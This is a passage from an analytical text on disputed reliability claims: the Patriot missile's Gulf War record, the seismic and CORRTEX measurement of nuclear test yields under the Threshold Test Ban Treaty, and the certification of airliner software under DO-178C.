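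The evidence on the ground was also patchy. Israeli teams examined impact sites quickly and systematically, but in Saudi Arabia one Army engineer did the main survey, spending five days there in February and 19 in March. The engineer investigated only about a third of the Saudi engagements and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris.

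The Army's early assessments also relied on a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues informed during the war. In several cases, it recorded more destroyed Scuds than Iraq had launched. After the House committee's staff began to investigate, the Army stopped using the spreadsheet, gathered more information from its units and lowered its estimate of the success rate to 59%. When it presented the new assessment at a hearing in April 1992, auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, testified that the earlier material could not support the Army's earlier claim of about 70% success.

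### How the Army scored an engagement

Hildreth (1992) explained the Army's scoring rule to Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. The Army scored a "warhead kill" if Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode in the air, burn or become a dud. It scored a "mission kill" if Patriot diverted the Scud and there was no significant damage in the defended area. It scored "no kill" if the warhead exploded fully on the ground and caused significant damage. In April 1992 the Army counted 26 of 44 engagements (59%) as successes, made up of 22 warhead kills and four mission kills.

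Counting mission kills makes sense for a system that protects cities, since a warhead that lands in the desert hurts nobody, but it is hard to show that Patriot caused the result. Scuds were inaccurate and sometimes failed on their own. The House committee found that some Scuds that nobody had fired at also broke up and landed as duds. The Army would have treated this as evidence of a hit if a Patriot had been nearby. Two of the four mission kills were Scuds that Patriot had supposedly knocked off course, and the other two had exploded with reduced force. Sullivan and colleagues pointed out that the impact of a few 50-gram pellets would barely deflect a warhead, though the pellets might deflect it by changing its shape or the way it flew.

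For most of the warhead kills, the Army relied partly on the absence of reported damage. If the survey recorded no damage from a Scud, the Army took this as proof that the warhead had not exploded on the ground and credited Patriot. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended this reasoning before the House committee. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and Zraket said nobody could overlook such an explosion in a populated area.

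The argument is reasonable for Tel Aviv, where people would have noticed. But Hildreth found that the Scud could have landed on open or thinly populated land in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills. In another case, the survey recorded no damage, although American and Saudi officials had reported finding debris from a Scud and a Patriot in a crater.

Suppose Patriot missed all 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia, and searchers found damage from nine of them. Counting a Scud as a success whenever no damage was found would give 19 successes, a rate of 68%. The Army's actual rate was about 70% in Saudi Arabia and about 40% in Israel, where the searches were better. Patriot may really have done better in Saudi Arabia, but poor searches there would have produced the same pattern.

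The Army also expected Patriot to destroy Scuds because it had done well in earlier tests. When no crater is found, an analyst who shares this expectation will conclude that Patriot hit the Scud, while one who doubts it will suspect that the search missed the crater. This is similar to the experimenter's regress.

### The evidence behind the high-confidence kills

The Army rated its confidence in each score as high, medium or low. It had high confidence that about 25% of the engagements, or 11, were warhead kills. The deputy manager of the Patriot project said this meant the Army was more confident in these scores than in the others, not that it was certain.

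GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined these cases and found strong evidence for four of them, about 9% of all engagements. This included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing a sharp drop in the Scud's speed and debris in the air after the interception. For the remaining 16%, the Army had only weaker evidence, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close to the Scud.

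The ground station registered a probable kill when the interceptor exploded at about the expected time. The project's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could detonate at up to six times the required distance, where a kill was very unlikely or impossible, but "the system would still record a kill". The interceptor's pellets spread out as they travel, so at six times the distance only about 1/36 as many pass through each square metre.

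GAO's 9% is the share of engagements with good evidence of a kill, and Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. The House committee blurred this distinction when it said there was a strong case that Patriot had hit "only 9 percent". Raytheon's engineers later correctly objected that GAO had never calculated its own success rate. They also said that GAO had never used the word "strong", but a published summary of its review does.

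Israeli assessments were even less favourable. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur told the House committee that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. In 1993 Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's defence minister and chief of staff during the war, said it had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. During the war, a team of Israeli experts studied the engagements with American officers and Raytheon staff. The Israeli government has not released its studies, however, and Raytheon's engineers say Israeli data and analyses played a major part in the Army's own score for Patriot in Israel.

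Theodore Postol of MIT first challenged the Army with figures that seemed to show damage in Israel increasing after Patriot arrived. Robert Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, used the same reports to calculate that casualties and destroyed buildings had fallen by 33% to 57%. Postol's figures were useful against a claim of 96% success, because a defence that good should have reduced the damage dramatically, but not against the Army's later claim of only about 40% in Israel.

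### What the news videos could show

Postol and George Lewis, also of MIT, then analysed the news videos. The cameras took 30 frames a second, so a Scud falling at about 2,100 metres a second moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within about 10 metres of the Scud to be effective. The videos therefore could not show whether a close explosion was close enough. Lewis and Postol instead looked for explosions so far from the Scud that an error of one frame made no difference (*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, 1993).

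They began with the first frame that showed a Patriot's fireball. Air resistance stops the hot gas within a few thousandths of a second, so the fireball stays almost still in the sky and provides a fixed point even when the camera is moving. They measured how far the Scud moved on the screen relative to the fireball from one frame to the next. They then divided the distance between the Scud and the centre of the fireball by the Scud's movement per frame to get a number, N.

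If the fireball covered the Scud in that first frame, Lewis and Postol recorded a "fireball overlap", which could have been a hit or a miss, and did not estimate the gap. If N was at least 3, they recorded a "clear miss". No case fell between these two categories, and N averaged about 10 for clear misses.

The Patriot exploded at some moment between two video frames, so the Scud kept moving for up to one frame interval before the fireball was recorded. If the fireball appears behind the Scud by N times the distance the Scud travels per frame, the gap at the moment of the explosion was at least (N − 1) times that distance. For one interceptor over Riyadh on 26 January, N was about 9, which puts the gap at 560 metres or more. Lewis and Postol suggested that this Patriot had failed to find a target and destroyed itself.

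A camera looking partly along the Scud's path makes the gap look smaller than it is. But it shrinks the distance per frame by the same proportion, so N stays about the same if the Patriot exploded near the path. If the Patriot exploded far from the path, it missed anyway.

By the time of the panel's review, Lewis and Postol had classified 32 filmed attempts to intercept up to 17 Scuds. In 24 the Patriot clearly missed, and in the other eight its fireball covered the Scud on video. In ten engagements, every filmed interceptor was a clear miss. In the other seven, at least one fireball covered the Scud, so they checked whether an object came out of it on the same path and whether there was a flash or heavy damage on the ground. Four of these Scuds changed visibly, as if a Patriot had hit them, but Lewis and Postol concluded that none of their warheads had been destroyed as a result. For another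 12 engagements, in which the videos did not show the Scud and the fireball together, they based their scores mostly on flashes and damage on the ground.

They counted 28 failures and no warhead kills in 29 engagements. They left the other engagement undecided because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area. A few engagements may appear twice from different camera angles, but excluding those still leaves 26 failures. The Army's success rate implies at most 18 failures in the whole war, so the two results conflict even if every unfilmed engagement was a success.

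GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the videos could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. The experts GAO consulted said that test ranges filmed at 120 to 250 frames a second, one camera could not measure distance in three dimensions, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. The points about frame rate and depth are correct, but they only rule out measuring the exact distance of a miss. Splicing was a more serious risk, and Lewis and Postol used unedited tapes where they could get them.

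### Could any engagement have passed?

In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) argued that the video criteria "all but guarantee" a verdict of failure. Stein was by then a vice president of Raytheon, John Kantelis an engineer there, and Peter Zimmerman a physicist who had criticised the video analysis before Congress. The three sorted the 29 engagements, including the undecided one, by what they considered the best evidence of failure in each.

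| Best evidence of failure | Engagements | Response of Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage on the ground | 8 | Accepted as failures |
| Every filmed interceptor was a clear miss | 4 | A hit can look like a miss, and recovered debris points to two successes |
| An object left the fireball apparently unchanged | 3 | A disabled warhead could look the same |
| A flash on the ground | 12 | Something other than an exploding warhead could have caused it |
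| Other reasons | 2 | The reasoning is unsound |

They mainly argued that Patriot could disable a warhead without blowing it apart. A few pellets might wreck the fuse or batteries, and the warhead would keep falling along the same path, looking much the same on video. If it flashed on hitting the ground, Lewis and Postol would count the intercept as a failure.

Lewis and Postol (2000), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, answered that their criteria were reasonable and that a successful interception would have had effects easy to see on the videos. Their argument is persuasive for warheads that exploded in the air, but less so for those that became duds. One Scud visibly changed after a fireball covered it, made no flash and turned out to be a dud. Lewis and Postol still scored it as a failure because they thought Patriot's pellets could not have reached the fuse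 without setting off the explosive in front of it. Stein and colleagues rejected that argument, and the case is probably too uncertain to count for either side.

The contradiction with the Army's rate depends mainly on counting the flashes as failures. The eight engagements with heavy damage and six others in which every filmed interceptor clearly missed add up to 14 failures, fewer than the 18 the Army admitted. Adding the other engagements that ended in a flash brings the total to 23.

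Stein and colleagues suggested that burning fuel or the force of the impact could have caused the flashes. An intact Scud hitting the ground releases about 2,700 million joules, more than the 1,100 million in its explosive. They also cited tests in which 7.5-gram tungsten cubes made bright flashes on impact. But a warhead that has separated from its missile would release only about 74 million joules on impact, and most of the fuel would fall separately and more slowly.

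The videos also provide a rough check on whether the flashes were exploding warheads. In six engagements there was both a flash and heavy damage, so a warhead had almost certainly exploded. The one dud made no visible flash, which fits that explanation, but one dud is a small sample, and Lewis and Postol were not sure that the camera had followed it all the way down.

Sullivan and colleagues added that the Army had reported recovering only three duds among the Scuds it engaged, so nearly all the other warheads must have exploded. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army had counted only duds intact enough to confirm, and that small craters showed other warheads had also failed to explode. Lewis and Postol denied that the Army used the word "dud" in this narrower sense. The Army's crater records could be used to test the claim, but they are classified.

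Stein and colleagues also constructed an example in which a successful interception looks like a clear miss. The Scud has slowed to 1,000 metres a second, the Patriot crosses its path at 30 degrees, the camera looks almost along the path, and the fireball is 25 metres wide. The gap on the screen is 3.8 times the distance per frame.

Lewis and Postol replied that the fireballs in the videos looked at least 100 metres wide, so one that close to a Scud would have covered it. A photograph from a daytime test shows a burst about 10 metres wide, and nobody has explained why the fireballs in the videos looked so much larger. Stein and colleagues said that a 25-metre fireball could appear much larger if analysts misjudged the Scud's speed and the camera angle. Their calculation changed the speed and angle but kept the fireball 6.2 times as wide as the distance the Scud moved across the screen in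 each frame. But a faster Scud seen from a wider angle moves further in each frame. At the speed and angle they took as typical of the videos, a 25-metre fireball would be only about as wide as that distance.

Lewis and Postol were less convincing when they said the example's 7-degree camera angle was far outside the usual range, because their 1993 article gave typical angles of 6 to 37 degrees. Even so, the example produces a gap of 3.8, and the average clear miss was about 10, so the example cannot account for most of the clear misses.

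### The physicists' panel and the classified records

Jeremiah Sullivan of the University of Illinois chaired the panel that the American Physical Society appointed in 1993. The panel examined the method behind the video scores but did not remeasure the tapes, so it could not confirm the measurements. It rejected the main objections to the method and called the video scores "profoundly incompatible" with the Army's. The panel said a new analysis might change the scores of some engagements but was extremely unlikely to change the finding that Patriot had performed very poorly.

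One panel member, O'Dean Judd, supported these conclusions but doubted whether the bright falling object in the videos was always the warhead. The panel had identified it mainly by its speed. It usually fell from a height of around 11 kilometres to the ground in about 10 seconds, whereas an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50. Stein and colleagues calculated that the same times were also consistent with other heights and speeds. This casts doubt on the exact distances in metres, but an object falling that fast is still unlikely to have been a fuel tank.

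The recovered debris is harder for outsiders to judge. Stein and colleagues said that in two engagements where the videos showed only clear misses, the Army had found Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments or with Patriot parts embedded in it. Lewis and Postol replied that this did not show that Patriot had destroyed the warheads. Many Patriots exploded among falling debris, so a hole in part of a Scud is weak evidence unless someone can show which part it was and when the fragment struck. The cameras may also have missed another interceptor.

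Sullivan and colleagues thought a study combining the videos with the Army's records could resolve the discrepancy. If the Army released its score for each Scud, outsiders could at least see which engagements were in dispute. In March 1994 the society offered to do such a study if it could see the classified data. The Pentagon declined in May, saying another independent review would add little to its understanding of Patriot's wartime performance and be of little use for future upgrades.

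Access to the Army's files would not supply data that nobody recorded. The available evidence is enough to reject the 96% claim and makes 59% very unlikely. It cannot show whether Patriot destroyed a few warheads or none, because the answer depends on a handful of engagements with ambiguous debris, duds or incomplete video.

The Patriot programme office carried out the official assessments with technical help from the manufacturer, Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study how it performed in war. They also recommended sending technical staff with new weapons to collect data during combat. Stein and colleagues agreed almost completely with these lessons. They said that small, rugged recorders able to store long engagements did not exist in 1991,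 and that Patriot had since become the first operational ground-based tactical air defence system to have them.

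## How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measuring nuclear tests

In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. The dispute was about compliance rather than reliability, but it raised the same difficulties over measurement and access. American scientists had to estimate the size of explosions at a site they could not visit, and they disagreed about which formula to use. The two governments eventually measured the same explosions together and wrote rules for measuring later ones, whereas in the Patriot dispute the Pentagon turned down a joint study of the records.

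President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

The limit came from bargaining among US officials, not from what scientists could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The secretary of state then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. The two governments also agreed not to count one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year as violations, because nobody can predict a new weapon's yield exactly.

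### From ground motion to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, pulses of compression that travel through the body of the Earth to stations thousands of kilometres away. A seismologist measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, divides it by the duration of one cycle, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, m. Seismologists relate this to the yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula:

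m = a + b log Y

They find a and b by fitting the formula to explosions whose yields they know. The Americans could use their own tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French tests in the Sahara. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there and the constant a is higher.

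The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives formulas for both places, from a time when scientists knew the yields at each:

Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y

East Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of 6.13 for a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula would give about 420 kilotons, almost three times the limit.

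In the 1980s seismologists handled the difference by subtracting a fixed correction from the Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. Lynn Sykes and colleagues at Columbia University put it at 0.35. If b is 0.75, leaving out a correction of 0.35 multiplies the inferred yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9. If 0.35 is right, smaller corrections would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like this:

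| Correction subtracted | Inferred yield |
|---|---|
| None | 439 kilotons |
| 0.175 | 257 kilotons |
| 0.25 | 204 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |

### The charge of likely violations

The US Air Force ran the network that monitored Soviet tests. After the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force reported yields well over the 150-kiloton limit, and President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the magnitudes needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. By the arithmetic in the table, a test at the legal limit would still look like one of 257 kilotons after half the correction.

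Some critics thought any correction was an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984, said the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests that appeared to be 300 kilotons legal on paper. The correction was convenient, but the evidence for it was older than the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. Other measurements, including heat flow from the ground, showed that the rock under the western United States was unusually hot. In *Physics Today*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) traced the difference between the test sites to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle.

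The government raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated, but in 1987 President Ronald Reagan's administration still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the two main arguments for this charge. The first was that several Soviet tests had larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but this was to be expected given the geology. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years. This growth implied a violation if the Soviets had been testing up to the limit in those years, but they might have been testing below it, or have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site.

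Sykes and colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P waves gave an average of 153 kilotons and a maximum of 176. Adding surface waves where they were available reduced these figures to 150 and 161. Surface waves travel through the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock, so they provide a partly independent check on the P waves. The check was not fully independent because Sykes and colleagues had chosen 0.35 to make the estimates from the two kinds of wave agree. A correction of 0.25 would have raised the P-wave average to about 208 kilotons.

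Applying the same method to both countries gave a stronger argument against the charge. With a correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half of those tests should measure slightly over it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets, studied the whole pattern of Soviet tests and found it consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

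This evidence could not rule out one or two tests slightly above the limit, but it did not make violations likely either. Van der Vink and Paine report that in 1988 Congress asked William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, to explain the charge. Burns said violations were likely because the United States could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. This treats a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation. A government may put the burden of proof on its rival when deciding whether to sign a treaty, but doing so gives it no evidence of what the rival has done.

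### The case for measuring at the test site

American scientists had no Soviet explosion of known yield. Under the treaty's original protocol, each side would have given the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the Senate twice failed to complete, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data that might have reassured them therefore did not arrive until June 1988.

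The protocol also had no independent check on the declared yields, which was a good reason to want measurements at the site. If the Soviets had understated the yields of their calibration tests, the Americans would have fitted a value of a that was too high and underestimated every later test.

The Reagan administration proposed a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface tracks how fast the intact part shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, while seismic estimates of Soviet tests were accurate only to within a factor of 2. For a reading of 150 kilotons, these factors give 95% ranges of 115 to 195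 and 75 to 300 kilotons. The administration argued that the difference mattered because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, and a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons could help develop such warheads.

Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this was misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all measuring that low.

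But the second calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and according to the same study, most of the uncertainty came from not having calibrated the Soviet site. An error in the correction for that site would shift the readings for every test there in the same direction, which would make three low readings far less surprising. The administration exaggerated the danger, but it was right that recording more explosions from abroad could not remove this error.

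Seismologists also wanted to remove the systematic error, but thought a few measurements at the test site would be enough. Once they knew the yields of one or two Soviet tests, they could correct the formula and go back to measuring from a distance. They could reduce the remaining random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If three methods are each accurate to within a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. In Nevada, where the individual methods were on average more accurate than that, the combined factor was 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic measurements at a calibrated Soviet site would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

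CORRTEX's accuracy also depended on the rock and on careful work by both sides. At yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the cable's distance from the bomb changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the average estimate was 110 kilotons when analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 when they used a narrower window. They had learned which window to use from earlier tests in similar rock.

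The two sides therefore mainly disagreed about whether to use CORRTEX once or twice for calibration, or for every test above 50 kilotons, as the administration proposed. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine argued that the administration preferred routine use because it wanted to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX needs a hole next to the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test, which is the main task in policing a complete ban. Both men had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the administration, wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues" because it could not police a complete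 ban. His account is good evidence about motives, though it has no bearing on how accurate CORRTEX was.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each country measure a test at the other's site with both CORRTEX and seismic methods. Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In January 1988 teams visited each other's sites to prepare. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August, with Soviet scientists present to measure it, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The second was near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with Americans present.

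Each side had secrets to protect from visiting monitors. A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed recording of it would reveal the bomb's design and performance. The Americans had built their CORRTEX recorder so that it did not capture this information, and they could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada work the same way. The canister around the bomb was a harder problem. Visitors needed to inspect its outside, because a long canister or a second bomb could distort the shock wave and hide part of the yield. But for some experimental weapons, the canister's shape could reveal the design. Visitors might also spend about ten weeks at the site before a test and watch the preparations.

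In Nevada the Americans had CORRTEX cables in the bomb's own hole and in a separate one. The *Washington Post* reported that the cables measured yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. Its headline was "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the true yield was clearly below the limit.

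All three readings fit a yield of 140 kilotons if the methods were accurate to within a factor of 1.3. A single explosion cannot show which method was better, but this one showed the Americans, on their own test and with their preferred instrument, that a reading slightly above 150 kilotons was not proof of cheating.

The public learned less about the Soviet explosion. That day, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use, according to a second statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The US government then refused to release the explosion's yield or the yields of five earlier Soviet tests, which it had received for calibration. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued for the data and said Soviet officials had no objection to publication, but a court dismissed the case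 after the Soviet Union broke up.

### What the 1990 protocol fixed

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty in June 1990. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the shock wave at the site, as the Americans had wanted. It could also record the test at three designated seismic stations inside the testing country. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The protocol set rules for the canister and the position of the cable, so the two countries did not have to negotiate these for each test.

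The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had spent more than two years studying how well the United States could monitor the treaty and what Soviet visitors might learn. On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved ratification unanimously.

The two governments could reach this agreement partly because they were measuring a single physical quantity. Both defined a kiloton as a trillion calories, although they may have differed slightly over which energy to count. The treaty also limited the test explosions themselves, so a measurement only had to be accurate for the explosion being measured. Nobody had to judge whether a test resembled war, which was the question that divided people over the M85 bomblet.

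Joint measurement also let the two countries check their instruments. Seismologists could compare their estimate of a bomb's yield with a reading taken beside it. Physicists use this kind of calibration to escape the experimenter's regress. Neither country had to trust the yield the other reported, whereas under the 1974 protocol each would have had to.

Each side let the other measure tests at its own site, which made the intrusion easier to accept and to limit. The Americans had to allow in Nevada whatever they demanded in Kazakhstan, so they had a reason to ask only for what an accurate reading required. The same rule protected the Soviets from a standard that applied only to them. This kind of agreement works best between two parties with similar secrets and similar sites. A weapons manufacturer and a campaign group could not make one, because the group has no test range to open in return.

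The agreement also required political will. The 1974 protocol already contained the basic idea of calibrating with tests of known yield, and the Americans had developed CORRTEX by the mid-1970s. But the governments used them only after Gorbachev had come to power and both sides wanted an agreement, though for different reasons. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow went along with the American approach because it was seeking cuts in nuclear and conventional forces and did not want to offend Washington.

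The agreement did not officially settle the old accusation. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and said that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. It also did not say how large a reading would prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would make a violation likely, much as police allow a small margin above a speed limit.

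Outsiders gradually got some of the data they had lacked. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic array in Norway had recorded waves traveling through the Earth's crust from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. This supports the seismologists' view, although four is a small sample. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presents a new formula for the Kazakh site that closely fits yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

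The new rules did not help detect secret tests, and CORRTEX was unreliable for explosions below several tens of kilotons. The Bush administration said it would need a period of experience with the rules before considering any further limits on testing, but did not say how long. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

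## Airliner certification and machine-learning components

An aviation authority must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under agreements between governments, foreign authorities usually accept most of the first authority's findings. A certificate is therefore a reliability claim that the manufacturer, its regulator and many other countries accept before the aircraft enters service.

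The reliability claim for an airliner is also much stronger than the claims about bomblets or interceptors. The manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No practical test can show this, yet airliners seem to be about that reliable. The certification system worked with little international dispute until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of that design.

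### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Engineers begin a safety assessment by working out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. They classify each of these failure conditions by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully developers must write any software that could cause it.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate | Software level | Software objectives |
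|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

Regulators derived the last target from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. That made one accident in ten million hours a reasonable limit for all the systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so the limit for each was one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering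 a given catastrophic failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

For hardware, engineers calculate these rates by combining the failure rates of parts. If three pumps each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

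Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. It fails in situations that its developers got wrong. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the one-in-a-billion target explicitly excluded software faults. Developers instead follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. The standard lists objectives for each software level. Developers must write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and trace all the code back to a requirement, so that the program does only what the requirements specify.

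Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with four yes-or-no conditions has 16 possible combinations, but as few as five well-chosen tests can meet the Level A rule.

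Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. The committee that drafted the previous version of the standard considered setting numerical limits for software errors and concluded that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage that gives the same reason for not providing guidance on software reliability models.

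### Why testing cannot prove the target

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft would need 340 years, and any design change in that time would weaken the evidence from earlier hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether developers could predict a finished program's reliability by extrapolating from how its failure rate fell as they fixed bugs. They tried this on published data for six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They extended the trend to the level needed for flight control, which they put at about three failures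 in 10^15 inputs. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns when they analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

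Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on, so that one faulty version cannot bring down the aircraft. If three versions each fail on one in a million inputs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, and some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The M85's two fuzes had a similar weakness, because both relied on the same detonator.

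Even if developers have never seen two versions fail together, they cannot safely assume that the versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

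A good development process is not enough to prove that software is ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a method that has produced ultra-reliable software all ten times it has been used. If nobody had any view about the method beforehand, the chance that it will work the next time is only 11 in 12. This is a serious objection to treating compliance with DO-178C as proof of the one-in-a-billion failure rate, although regulators do not formally claim that compliance proves it.

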